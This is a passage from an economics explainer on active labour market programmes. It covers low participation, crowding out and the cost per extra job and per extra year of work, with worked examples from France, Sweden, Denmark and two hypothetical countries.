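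Governments also struggle to raise participation. In France, 35% of the people offered the programme enrolled, and nearly half of those who declined said they had found a job or were about to start one. In Sweden, the extra meetings were mostly compulsory, but only 23% of the people in the group attended any. Some had already found work, and caseworkers had failed to tell many about the programme. Multiplying a trial's effect on participants by the number of people eligible would therefore greatly overstate the national gain.

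Expansion does have one clear advantage, which is that the cost of designing a course or an IT system is spread over more people.

### What each extra job costs

Country D's larger gain may simply reflect a larger budget. Dividing the cost by the number of extra jobs gives

cost per extra job = cost per place ÷ (programme effect × (1 − share crowded out))

At €5,000 a place in both countries, an extra job costs about €83,000 in C (5,000 ÷ (0.08 × 0.75)) and €167,000 in D, so C is ahead again on this measure. D's course is half as effective, so it is better value only if it costs less than half as much. At €2,000 a place, for example, its cost per extra job falls to about €67,000 and D regains the lead.

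The average can mislead a government that is deciding whether to expand. The 675 jobs from C's extra places would cost about €222,000 each, so C might do better to spend the money on something else, even though its existing course is good value.

Ignoring crowding out can make the cost per extra job look reasonable even when a programme creates none. The French programme cost €585 more per participant than ordinary help. A comparison within the same areas suggests a cost of about €10,000 per extra stable job. Comparing participants with jobseekers in areas without the programme raises the figure to about €16,000. When Crépon and colleagues also count the people who lost out, they find no extra jobs.

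The estimated effect on Danish government finances changes just as much. Extra help cost 2,122 kroner per person and shortened unemployment by 1.1 months, saving 16,280 kroner in benefits. The usual calculation therefore gives the government a net gain of 14,158 kroner per participant. But when Gautier and colleagues simulated a programme for every unemployed person, government spending on benefits and the programme rose by 4%. That figure depends on their model, and some alternative versions predict a slight fall in unemployment, but the programme's costs to society still exceed its benefits in those versions.

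Because extra jobs last for different lengths of time, programmes should also be compared by their cost per extra year of work. The French programme brought jobs forward by about four months, so even the favourable figure of €10,000 per job amounts to about €30,000 per extra year of work. If each of Country C's extra jobs lasts five years, the equivalent figure there is about €17,000. Training would then be better value than job-search help, although it costs eight times as much per job.

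Few countries could produce a ranking on this basis. *Cost‑effective Active Labour Market Policies*, an OECD working paper, finds gaps in countries' capacity to evaluate programmes, including their capacity to carry out full cost-benefit analyses that cover social outcomes. Even basic costs can be hard to establish. To estimate the cost of the Swedish meetings, Cheung and colleagues had to ask caseworkers how long each one took. The answer was 75 minutes, including preparation and paperwork.
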